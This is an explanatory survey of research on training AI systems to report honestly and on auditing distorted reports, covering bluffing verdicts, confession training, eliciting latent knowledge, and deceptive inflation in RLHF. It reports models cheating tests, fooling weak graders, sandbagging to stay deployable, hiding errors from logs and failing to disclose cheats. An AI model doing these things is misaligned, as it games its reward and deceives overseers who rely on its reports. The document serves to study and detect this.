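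### A verdict that no test can confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study the case where the false report is always rewarded, so that q is 1. A model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a test can confirm. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because they can miss bugs. The model therefore also earns the reward for "correct" on every buggy function whose bug the tests miss. On such a function, the false report "correct" earns b for certain, while a counterexample earns r only if it works.

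The training method was GRPO, a policy gradient method that here sampled eight answers to each prompt and reinforced those that earned more than the group's average. Suppose a bluff earns b = 0.6, a working counterexample earns r = 1, and the model's counterexamples work with probability p = 0.77. If two of the eight answers are bluffs, the group's average reward is about 0.73. The six attempts at a counterexample earn 0.77 on average, so training makes attempts more common and bluffs rarer. If r were only 0.7, an attempt would earn 0.54 on average, and training would make bluffs more common instead. Attempts and bluffs earn the same on average when pr = b, which for this model means an r of about 0.78.

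Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language, as a stand-in for code. The model is given facts, rules and a goal, and must answer whether the goal follows. If A and B are facts, C follows from A and B, and D follows from C, then D is derivable. If the last rule is changed so that D follows from an unproved statement F, D is not derivable. A proof can confirm that a goal is derivable, and a complete list of everything that follows can confirm that it isn't. Bottman and Oblomkov nevertheless gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this answer would correspond to "correct" in the programming task.

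Honesty was measured as the share of underivable goals that the model called underivable. Strictly speaking, this measures truthfulness, because it compares the model's verdicts with the facts and not with its beliefs. But even after models had stopped reporting the difference between derivable and underivable goals, a probe of their internal states could still distinguish the two, so ignorance doesn't explain their false verdicts.

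The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before reinforcement learning, its refutations were valid 77 per cent of the time and it was honest 99 per cent of the time. The last column shows runs in which software rewarded honest verdicts at random, as explained below.

| Reward r | pr/b | Final honesty, checked pay | Final honesty, random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
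| 0.722 | 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.737 | 0.95 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| 0.831 | 1.07 | 94–96% | 87% |
| 2.329 | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, including two models that judged short Python functions. They counted a run as collapsed if honesty was 20 per cent or less at the end. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Both code models collapsed when pr/b was 0.95 or lower, and stayed honest about buggy programs when it was 2 or 3.

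The same comparison applies to false claims of ignorance. In a third task, a model solved grade-school mathematics problems and earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves the differences within a group unchanged, so "I don't know" is equivalent to a certain reward of λ, and a right answer to 1 + λ. The model was right 70 per cent of the time, so "I don't know" earns more on average than answering once λ exceeds 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, the model said "I don't know" to at most 3 per cent of problems. With four times that penalty, it did so for at least 99 per cent, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

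### Why random pay fails

Some runs in the table ended with the model reporting honestly even though pr/b started slightly below 1. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checker with a lottery that paid r for an honest verdict 77 per cent of the time, whether or not the refutation was valid. Both schemes therefore paid the same on average at the start, but only the checker paid more as the model's refutations improved.

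When pr/b started at 0.95, checked training raised the share of valid refutations from 77 per cent to between 86 and 87 per cent. That brought pr/b to about 1.06, and honesty recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the refutations have to improve before bluffs replace them. If the model stops attempting refutations, it gets no more practice and honesty never recovers. By the end of training, refutations were valid 12 percentage points more often than before, and only about one of those points came from the model skipping cases it tended to fail.

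In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed. Of the checked runs, five stayed honest or recovered, two collapsed and two ended in between. However, the checker can make up only a small deficit. On harder problems, where p was 0.66, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted before the results were in that a checked run starting at 0.92 had a 4 to 13 per cent chance of recovering within 160 updates. None of the three runs did, and they ended 20 to 47 per cent honest, compared with at most 0.2 per cent under the lottery.

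Developers therefore can't judge a reward for honesty by its average size. Raters who approve admissions but can't tell good evidence from bad would resemble the lottery, even if they gave the same average reward as a careful checker.

### The pull of correct programs

So far the comparison has covered only buggy programs, but "correct" is the right answer for many others. When training rewards it there, the update also makes the same network more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. With this effect included, an update makes the model more honest about buggy programs if

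pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

The subscript t marks the buggy programs and o the correct ones. The terms are:

- p, as before, except that programs on which the model still gives both verdicts count for more.
- W_t and W_o, which measure how undecided the model is about each kind of program. A program that the model calls buggy with probability h adds h(1 − h), so a coin flip adds 0.25 and a settled verdict adds almost nothing.
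- c, the amount by which the right verdict on a correct program earns more than the wrong one.
- s, which measures how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the two kinds don't affect each other and 1 if updates shift all verdicts alike.

In the Datalog task, derivable goals take the place of correct programs. For the model with p = 0.77, W_o was 1.57 times W_t before training, c was about 1, b was 0.6 and s was 1.03. This gives

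κ = 1.03 × 1.57 × 1 / 0.6 ≈ 2.7

For an honest report to earn more than a false one at the first update, pr/b would have to exceed 3.7, which requires an r of about 2.9. The model soon settled on the right answer for derivable goals. Within 13 to 18 updates, almost none of these goals still received both verdicts, so W_o and κ were close to zero. From then on, an honest report earned more if r was above 0.78.

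Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition by treating each update as small and replacing the effects between individual programs with averages. The condition gives the direction of a single update, not the end point of a run. It also assumes that training only subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. They calculate that this would lower the Datalog model's threshold from an r of 0.78 to 0.6, but they didn't test this version.

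The condition explains why runs just above the threshold got worse before they got better. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the Datalog model's honesty fell from 99 per cent to between 84 and 94, then rose to between 94 and 98. The code models' honesty fell much further at 1.25. One identified 66 per cent of buggy programs as buggy before training, none after 30 updates, and 39 per cent after 100. A developer who stopped at update 30 would have concluded that the reward taught the model to bluff.

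Removing the correct programs from training makes κ zero. In the one run without them, the same code model called 92 per cent of buggy programs buggy after ten updates, compared with 26 per cent in the ordinary run. But it also came to call every correct program buggy, because it was never rewarded for calling correct programs correct.

A large reward for counterexamples can have a similar effect even when some programs are correct. The updates on buggy programs then outweigh those on correct ones, and the verdict "buggy" becomes more common. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models.

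| Model | Correct programs called correct, before training | At pr/b = 2 | At pr/b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models also caught 93 and 87 per cent of buggy programs, so a test that used only buggy programs would have made this reward look best. The false alarms earned no reward, because no counterexample to a correct program can work. They are therefore a side effect of shared parameters rather than misreports, much like the spillover from a model's answers to its reasoning. Only a narrow range of ratios avoids both problems, because the code models' honesty rises from the first update only at ratios above about 2.1.

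### Paying generously, then cutting

A model that has improved under a large reward can stay honest under a smaller one. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with pr/b well above 1 and cutting the reward r only when the trained model's success rate p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 after the cut.

Training the Datalog model for 100 updates with r = 2.329 raised p to 0.87. After r was then cut to 0.737, the ratio was 1.06 and the model stayed between 89 and 99 per cent honest for another 100 updates. Models trained with r = 0.737 from the start fell to between 6 and 48 per cent honest before recovering.

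When the generous phase used random pay instead, p stayed at 0.76, so the ratio after the cut was 0.93. Honesty fell to 29 per cent, then recovered to 83 per cent under the checker. The check during the generous phase therefore prevented a large drop in honesty, though in this run the model would have ended up fairly honest without it.

The schedule made more difference on the harder problems. Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.92. Three runs that started from the improved model ended 78 to 82 per cent honest, while the three that had used this reward from the start ended 20 to 47 per cent honest.

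The schedule remains untested on code, where the generous phase could push the model over the ceiling and make it call correct programs buggy. The code results also come from one run at each ratio, and none of the models had more than 3.8 billion parameters. When both verdicts can come with proof, a simpler option is to give no reward for unsupported claims. Datalog models trained that way stayed 90 to 99.5 per cent honest throughout.

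### Confessions with their own reward

Few self-reports come with a proof that software can check. In OpenAI's confessions method, a second model instead judges each confession and scores it only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

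The judge can be fooled, like any other grader. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually earn more reward anyway, because admitting a fault is easier than hiding it. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. An honest solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while an attempt to trick the grader has a 50 per cent chance of working, so the model earns more on average by cheating. In its confession, a denial might also fool the judge 50 per cent of the time. But the model can instead show how it tricked the tests, and if the judge accepts such an admission more than 50 per cent of the time, admitting earns more.

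Here, r and b from the comparison at the start of this section are equal, so an honest report earns more than a false one whenever p is greater than q. Barak and colleagues expect p to be high because a judge can check one specific fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. They also expect deliberate and serious misbehaviour to be the easiest to prove.

The scheme doesn't discourage cheating. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of honest confessions, and each success earns 1 point. Cheating and admitting it then earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 points on average. Cheating and denying it earns 1.0, as does an honest attempt with an honest confession, so the model does best by cheating and admitting it. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

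One experiment tested the argument by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to fool it by writing the required number after each sentence. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers with the wrong word counts. Its grading of confessions didn't suffer in the same way, and the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Confessions were also highly accurate when the model had met the required counts, so it hadn't simply learned to admit fault every time.

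This is good evidence that training can corrupt one output and improve another under the same judge. But the fault was unusually easy to confess, because the instruction was explicit and even a judge that counts badly can check a sentence once the model points to it. The experiment leaves open whether a weak judge could verify an admission that an argument was slanted or that a plan ignored a risk.

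Barak and colleagues also tested the model on tasks unlike those used in training, and compared its confessions before and after training. Another model classified each confession by whether it admitted that the bad behaviour had broken an instruction, mentioned the behaviour only in passing, expressed doubt, omitted the behaviour or denied it. Training made full admissions significantly more common when the behaviour had occurred. It changed little when the behaviour hadn't occurred, because the model already made few false admissions before training.

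The gains varied, and on one test the trained model seemed to do worse. That test looks for sandbagging, or failing on purpose. The model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 per cent, so it may give wrong answers to stay below that score. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so because of the deployment rule. That makes the worse result less alarming, but without the motive, a reader can't tell whether the model is hiding its ability or is bad at the task.

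Barak and colleagues gave monitors a model's confession, its chain of thought, or both, and in many cases the confession alone was less useful than the chain of thought. In several of those cases, the monitor had to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Being influenced by a hint doesn't break the model's instructions, so a confession doesn't have to mention it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another objection. Confession training changes the same parameters that produce the answer, so it could in theory make the model worse at its task. The paper proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter instead, a small set of added parameters that is inactive while the model answers. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing parameters, because the confessing model has access to the internal states that produced the answer, but they haven't yet measured how much this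 improves its confessions.

### When the model isn't sure what it did

Rewarding honesty can't make a model report a fault it hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues found that failures to confess were more common when the model had been confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose.

A model that is partly aware of a fault may have an incentive to misreport. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of true reports, 50 per cent of false denials and 10 per cent of false admissions. If the model gives the fault a probability f, its expected rewards are

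- for admitting it: 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)
- for denying it: 0.5f + 0.9(1 − f)

Admitting earns more than denying only if f is above two thirds. A model with f = 0.6 believes it probably broke the instruction, but its expected reward is 0.58 for admitting and 0.66 for denying. Denying earns more here because the judge misses false denials more often than it accepts false admissions. OpenAI's confession format partly avoids this problem because it includes a section where the model can say it isn't sure.

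Raising the reward for admissions would lower the two-thirds threshold, but it would also encourage false admissions, just as a high reward for counterexamples made the code models call correct programs buggy. Some models already confess too readily. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including making up citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5 per cent.

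### When nobody asks about the fault

Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer people's questions honestly and still not reveal what they didn't think to ask about. If neither the prompt nor the judge mentions a fault, a confession that omits it earns as much reward as one that includes it. The van might truthfully confess to a missing signature without mentioning that it left the parcel in the rain.

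Asking a model for a report can make it much more likely to disclose cheating. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. In all 55 cheating runs, the model had written code to suit the faulty test. When a prompt then asked for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, the model disclosed the cheat every time. Before that prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 hadn't mentioned it in any of their 52 runs, but they had mostly written no visible text at all, so they had left the cheat out rather than given a false account. The prompt also asked what the model had changed, which directly covered the cheat because it was a change to the code.

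Agents don't always disclose a problem they have recognised. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model cheated in 65 to 86 per cent of episodes. The agents recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95 per cent of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27 per cent, so confusion can't explain most of the gap. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares 44 model versions, estimates that agents mentioned such a conflict in 51 per cent of reports from cheating runs, compared with 83 per cent from honest runs.

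Ghosh requested the report after the task was over, while Ozer and Nti's agents submitted their reports as part of the task. An agent may be less willing to disclose a problem while its work is awaiting acceptance. But the two studies also used different models and prompts, so they can't show whether the timing mattered.

### When an admission has consequences

OpenAI's argument depends on the model losing nothing by confessing. If admissions are accepted 90 per cent of the time and denials 50 per cent, admitting earns 0.4 points more on average. If an admission leads to a later loss of more than 0.4 points, denying earns more overall. The van could lose that much if dispatchers gave the next day's parcels to another driver after each confession.

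Developers might be tempted to create this loss themselves, because a confession identifies the behaviour they want to discourage. Suppose a model has earned 1 point by cheating, and developers cancel that point whenever it admits to this. The model then ends up with 0.9 points on average if it admits to cheating and 1.5 if it denies it. If training attributes this difference to the confession, it will teach the model to deny.

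OpenAI's separate reward prevents this within a single training episode. It may not be enough if the model has learned from other training, or from documents it has read, that admissions lead to retraining or replacement. The sandbagging test comes closest to this situation, since a model that fails on purpose to be deployed could prevent its deployment by admitting why it failed. The model may have left out its motives for that reason, or it may only have described its errors incompletely. Researchers could test which explanation is right by attaching a known penalty to admissions, varying its size, and recording the point at which the model begins to deny faults it had previously confessed. Barak and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

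## Can feedback make an agent honest about what the grader cannot see?

A judge can check an admission of fault if the model points to the evidence. But an agent may know things that its graders cannot check, and developers can then reward only the answers that look right to them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report what it knows in such cases.

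In their example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that predicts the video correctly must represent the swap in some form, even though the video shows a diamond. Developers therefore add a report head, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

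### Two reporters with the same reward

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator expresses the predictor's conclusions in terms people understand. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer the grader rewards |
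|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The grader is right in the first three cases, and both reporters earn full reward. If training contains only cases like these, the reward does not favor either reporter. In the fourth case, the human simulator's answer is a misreport because the network has represented the swap. If training includes such cases with the grader's mistaken labels, the human simulator earns more reward than the other reporter.

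### What the developers can observe

Friedl and colleagues state this problem as a theorem, using the causal influence diagrams they also use to define honesty. A variable is observable to whoever makes a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine is latent, though the AI can often infer it from the measurements. The developers see the same report, so sunshine is latent for them too, and the reward can't depend on it directly.

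An agent can know more than developers who see the same data. For example, a drone may infer the shapes of nearby objects from its laser range readings, while its operators see only a cloud of points that they can't interpret.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every set of circumstances. The agent is robustly capable if each policy earns the highest expected reward available. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams at zero, and the reward depends on the real wind. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

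A training strategy has three parts: a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting examples from situations they can create, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and those examples into a trained agent. The strategy solves the problem if the trained agent is robustly capable and answers honestly, including about variables the developers cannot observe.

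### When correct feedback rewards honesty

If the grader always knows the right answer, rewarding true answers also encourages honesty. The agent earns the most reward on average by giving the answer it considers most likely, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

However, graders make mistakes, and Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes from learnable ones. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the grader's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. They prove that if training contains learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gets more reward by matching the grader's verdict. The proof again assumes that the answer affects only the reward.

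Suppose dispatchers judge whether the van delivered a parcel undamaged, and 10 per cent of their verdicts are wrong at random. If the van gives damage a probability of 0.6, it should expect the verdict "damaged" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so reporting damage, the honest answer, still earns more. One-sided errors can reverse this, as they did for the judge that missed false denials more often than it accepted false admissions. If dispatchers miss 30 per cent of damaged parcels but never judge an undamaged one to be damaged, the probability of the verdict "damaged" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the van earns more by reporting the parcel as undamaged. The van can learn the direction of the dispatchers' errors even though nobody can predict which damaged parcels they will miss.

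### The impossibility theorem

Correct feedback during training isn't enough to guarantee honesty afterwards. The theorem has four premises:

- The reward follows the grader's best guess.
- The grader is right in all the training circumstances.
- The grader is wrong in at least one other set of circumstances.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. In other words, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

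It follows that the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the grader instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the grader. In training the grader is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that always matches the grader therefore gives the true answer every time in training, so the strategy could produce it. But when the grader is wrong, as with the perfect fake, this agent gives the same wrong answer.

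This argument holds even with more training examples of the same kind. It also applies to programs that a human engineer has labelled as correct or buggy. Even if every label is right, a model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which differs from the truth when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. Bottman and Oblomkov studied the related case of verdicts that no test can confirm.

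The theorem shows that developers can't be certain an agent is honest if they rely on behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely. It depends most on the fourth premise. Real training methods are not indifferent in the ordinary sense, since they start from a particular network and reach some solutions more easily than others. But the premise is about what developers know, so they escape the theorem only if they have a reason to believe that their method favours honesty. The agent's score in training can't give them that reason.

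Developers might be able to tell the two reporters apart by looking inside the network, where they compute their answers differently. Or they might have evidence that honesty on easy questions tends to carry over to hard ones. The theorem is consistent with both possibilities. However, it assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues regard a mismatch between those variables as a central difficulty, so the practical problem may be harder than the formal one.

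In a related result, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that a supervisor with limited capacity who sees only a model's text can't distinguish an honest system from one that fabricates plausibly. The paper proposes also giving the supervisor signals from the computation, such as how uncertain the model was about each token. It argues that a model can't control these signals independently under standard training. That might change if developers rewarded the signals themselves.

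### Graders who see only part of the work

An agent can also influence what the grader sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pieces of work and developers train the agent on a reward fitted to those comparisons. If people see only a log of the work, the fitted reward measures how good the work looks from the log.

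Call the average of people's estimates a policy's apparent value. Its overestimation error is the average amount by which people rate its work too highly, counting zero when they don't. Its underestimation error is the same for ratings that are too low. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to the policy that is really best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent's overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher.
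- *Overjustification* means that the agent's underestimation error is lower, but so is the true value of its work. The agent gives up something useful to make a better impression.

They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and training for apparent value leads away from the best policy, then at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

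The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. So it must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation than the best policy.

In the main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics chip, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point.

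If the log mentions only the drivers, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a user who sees such a log assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure. The true value of stopping is 1 and that of a hidden failure is −5, so the user values this log at −2. The table also shows a second case, in which CUDA installs successfully 10 per cent of the time and the user assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure.

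| Plan | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, training for apparent value teaches the agent to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 1.5. Hiding errors looks better than logging them unless the user's suspicion exceeds 83 per cent.

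The second case leads to overjustification. The agent should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious user would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the log will show that the agent hid nothing.

A user who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would not make these mistakes on average. For example, someone who knew that the agent always tries CUDA and hides errors would treat every short log as a failure. Hiding errors would then have an apparent value of 3, less than the 3.5 for logging them.

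Lang and colleagues reproduced both failures with a simulated user, then gave the learning algorithm the user's exact beliefs about each log to correct for. The agent still hid errors in the first case, but in the second it now stopped after installing the drivers. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can infer only an average value for these two kinds of success from the user's choices. It can therefore assign too much value to success with errors suppressed, which favours hiding them. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. In another example, where the user's choices did determine the right reward, the correction worked in both cases they tried.

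The user could ask the agent whether it had tried to install CUDA, but this would resolve the doubt only if the agent answered honestly. Getting an honest answer is the problem that Christiano and colleagues pose.

### Might training favour the honest reporter?

A penalty on complexity might favour an honest direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people interpret everything in the video, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. Christiano and colleagues reply that this depends on how the predictor represents the vault. If it represented the vault as individual atoms, the definition of a diamond could be very long, while the human simulator would stay the same size.

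Speed gives a somewhat better argument for the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude. But if the training questions require only easy human inferences, looking up the answer in a huge predictor could take longer than simulating those inferences. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of questions would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

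Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations, which could reveal a pattern even if each answer looks reasonable on its own. Suppose a plan includes a step that looks harmless to people but often leads to tampering. The predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent and a successful defence of the diamond 1 per cent, so the camera shows a diamond about half the time. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for that image, so a human simulator reports each about 25 per cent of the time. It reports both together only 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent if the two reports were independent. A direct translator's answers have no such negative correlation.

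A dishonest reporter might also learn to adjust its answers to pass this check. Christiano and colleagues think it probably could, but say their argument is far from conclusive. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that some training strategy can solve the problem even in the worst case.

A more direct approach is to find labels for cases where the two reporters disagree. One person could plant the perfect fake and label the case, while another saw only the video. Training would then reward the direct translator but not a simulator of the second person. But it might instead produce a simulator of a more careful person, who checks for every trick people could devise. This reporter would answer correctly in the new cases and still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

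AI assistants could help people recognise more tricks, but the same difficulty remains wherever the agent knows something the assistants cannot explain. In the terms of Friedl's theorem, better labels reduce the situations in which the grader is wrong but do not eliminate them. This could still be enough in practice if the agent cannot carry out any of the remaining tricks.

### Tests on language models

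In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn from a weak grader and then behave as though a better one were grading it. They described the grader in each training prompt, and after training they described a strict grader instead.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the grader was, which the prompt stated. The researchers then tested the model with a suggestibility of zero, which it had never seen in training.

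| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the grader | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures are averages over nine runs. With correct descriptions, the model learned to respond strongly to the description in six runs and stayed about as agreeable as the original model in three. Shuffled descriptions made no real difference, so the gain came from the information about the grader, not the extra text.

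This is evidence that a model can generalise from lenient graders to a stricter one. But the researchers could describe exactly how the grader erred, whereas the grader in the vault doesn't know that the diamond is a fake. The result also fits a model that simulates whichever grader the prompt describes. Such a model would be safe to rely on only if the perfect grader it simulated knew facts that no real grader could see.

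Harris and colleagues also explain why simplicity alone may not produce honesty. Earlier researchers found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes but copied others. A habit such as agreeing with the user is also simple, and training will favour it if it earns reward often enough.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) provides more direct evidence that honesty can generalise. Researchers trained models to admit simple errors, and this honesty carried over to very different tests, in which the models were given hidden objectives and told not to disclose them. The developers could check the training examples, so the method doesn't need a grader who can see the objective. But the researchers had written the objectives into the models' prompts. They warn that models may respond differently when training has produced the objective, and that an instruction is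 only a weak incentive to conceal it. Because the models could read their objectives in plain language, the tests also don't show whether such training would help a reporter describe something that the network represents in a form people don't understand.

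## How can a distorted report be detected?

Training alone can't guarantee an honest report, so developers have to audit the reports they get. If the truth later becomes known, they can compare it with the report. Otherwise, they can vary the reward for the report, alter the report and watch what the agent does, or examine the network's internal state.

### Comparing reports with outcomes

Suppose an auditor collects trips that played no part in training and on which the van reported 0.90. If its true chance of being on time was 0.82, about 82 in every 100 of these trips will have ended on time, give or take some luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

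√(0.82 × 0.18 / n)

where n is the number of trips. With 100 trips it is 0.038, so the gap of 0.08 is about two standard errors. With 400 trips it is 0.019, and the gap is about four. An auditor who raises the alarm at two standard errors would miss this exaggeration in nearly half of all samples of 100 trips, but in only about 2 per cent of samples of 400.

Dispatchers have to treat these trips as usual. In the example where warned customers go out, the chance is 0.82 when dispatchers see a report of 0.9, and it could change if the report were hidden from them.

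A gap shows that the report is wrong, but the van may have misjudged the traffic. The auditor can learn more by grouping the trips by how much the van gained from a high report. Suppose its reports are 0.03 too high when no second van is available to take its parcels, and 0.11 too high when one is. There is no obvious reason for the van to misjudge traffic more when a second van is available, so the extra 0.08 is probably a misreport. This inference fails if the second van works mainly on days when traffic is harder to predict, so it is best to assign the second van at random.

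Splitting the trips also stops opposite errors from cancelling out. Suppose the van reports 0.90 on 400 trips. On half of them, a high report lets it keep its parcels, so it overstates its chance of being on time and is on time 82 per cent of the time. On the other half, a low report brings help that earns it more, so it understates its chance and is on time 98 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 90 per cent, so the van looks calibrated. But the reported and actual rates differ by about three standard errors in the first group and about eight in the second.

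Researchers who study how people game classifiers have developed similar comparisons. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) uses extra data from settings where people had no reason to misreport, such as records from before a classifier was deployed. It also separates people who misreport a feature from people who really change it, by assuming that a false report doesn't affect anything the real feature causes. For example, a van's fuel use will change if it really drives more slowly, but not if it only reports a lower chance of success. Dispatchers act on the van's report whether or not it is true, so the assumption holds only for consequences they can't influence.

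*Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) compares agents with each other. One of its tests concerns upcoding in Medicare, which means recording more serious diagnoses than patients have in order to collect higher payments. The paper shows that the data can be used to rank agents by how much they game the system, but not to measure how much each one does. The ranking assumes that agents distort their reports only upwards and that gaming explains every difference between them. Without the second assumption, the van with the highest reports in a fleet on comparable routes might be exaggerating most or might just be the best driver.

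The same paper suggests "shadowing" studies, in which the decisions are visible but nobody acts on them. People may stop gaming a system once they no longer gain from it, but a trained network will usually keep reporting as before because its parameters no longer change. To see the effect of an incentive, an auditor therefore has to train the network under different rewards or change what it believes about them.

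### Varying what a report earns

Suppose developers freeze the van's driving and train two copies of its reporting network with a policy gradient. Both copies have the same penalty for inaccuracy, with λ = 1, but only the first gets a reward of β = 0.2 for each unit of report. The auditor then has both copies report on the same recorded trips. According to the earlier formula, the first copy's reports should be 0.1 higher. The auditor doesn't need to know how any of the trips ended, so this test also works for claims that nobody can check. Training runs also differ by chance, so the auditor needs several copies of each kind.

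If the driving isn't frozen, the auditor should track outcomes as well as reports. The van described earlier has a 60 per cent chance of success but parks until the deadline has passed, to make its report of 0 come true. If developers retrain it with a lower weight on accuracy (w = 1 instead of 4), it has reason to drive properly again, and both its report and its on-time rate should rise from 0 to about 60 per cent. Outcomes that change with the report show that the reward has changed the behaviour, whereas a change in the report alone shows that the reward has distorted the report.

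No published experiment has done quite this with a stated probability. The nearest one changes what a language model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing what the grader prefers. They used training rather than a prompt because a model may disbelieve information in a prompt, or recognise it as a test and behave accordingly. The documents never describe how AI models respond to the grader, so they give the trained models no behaviour to imitate.

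In the simplest version, the preferences concern coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure is

(rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy)

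which is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users.

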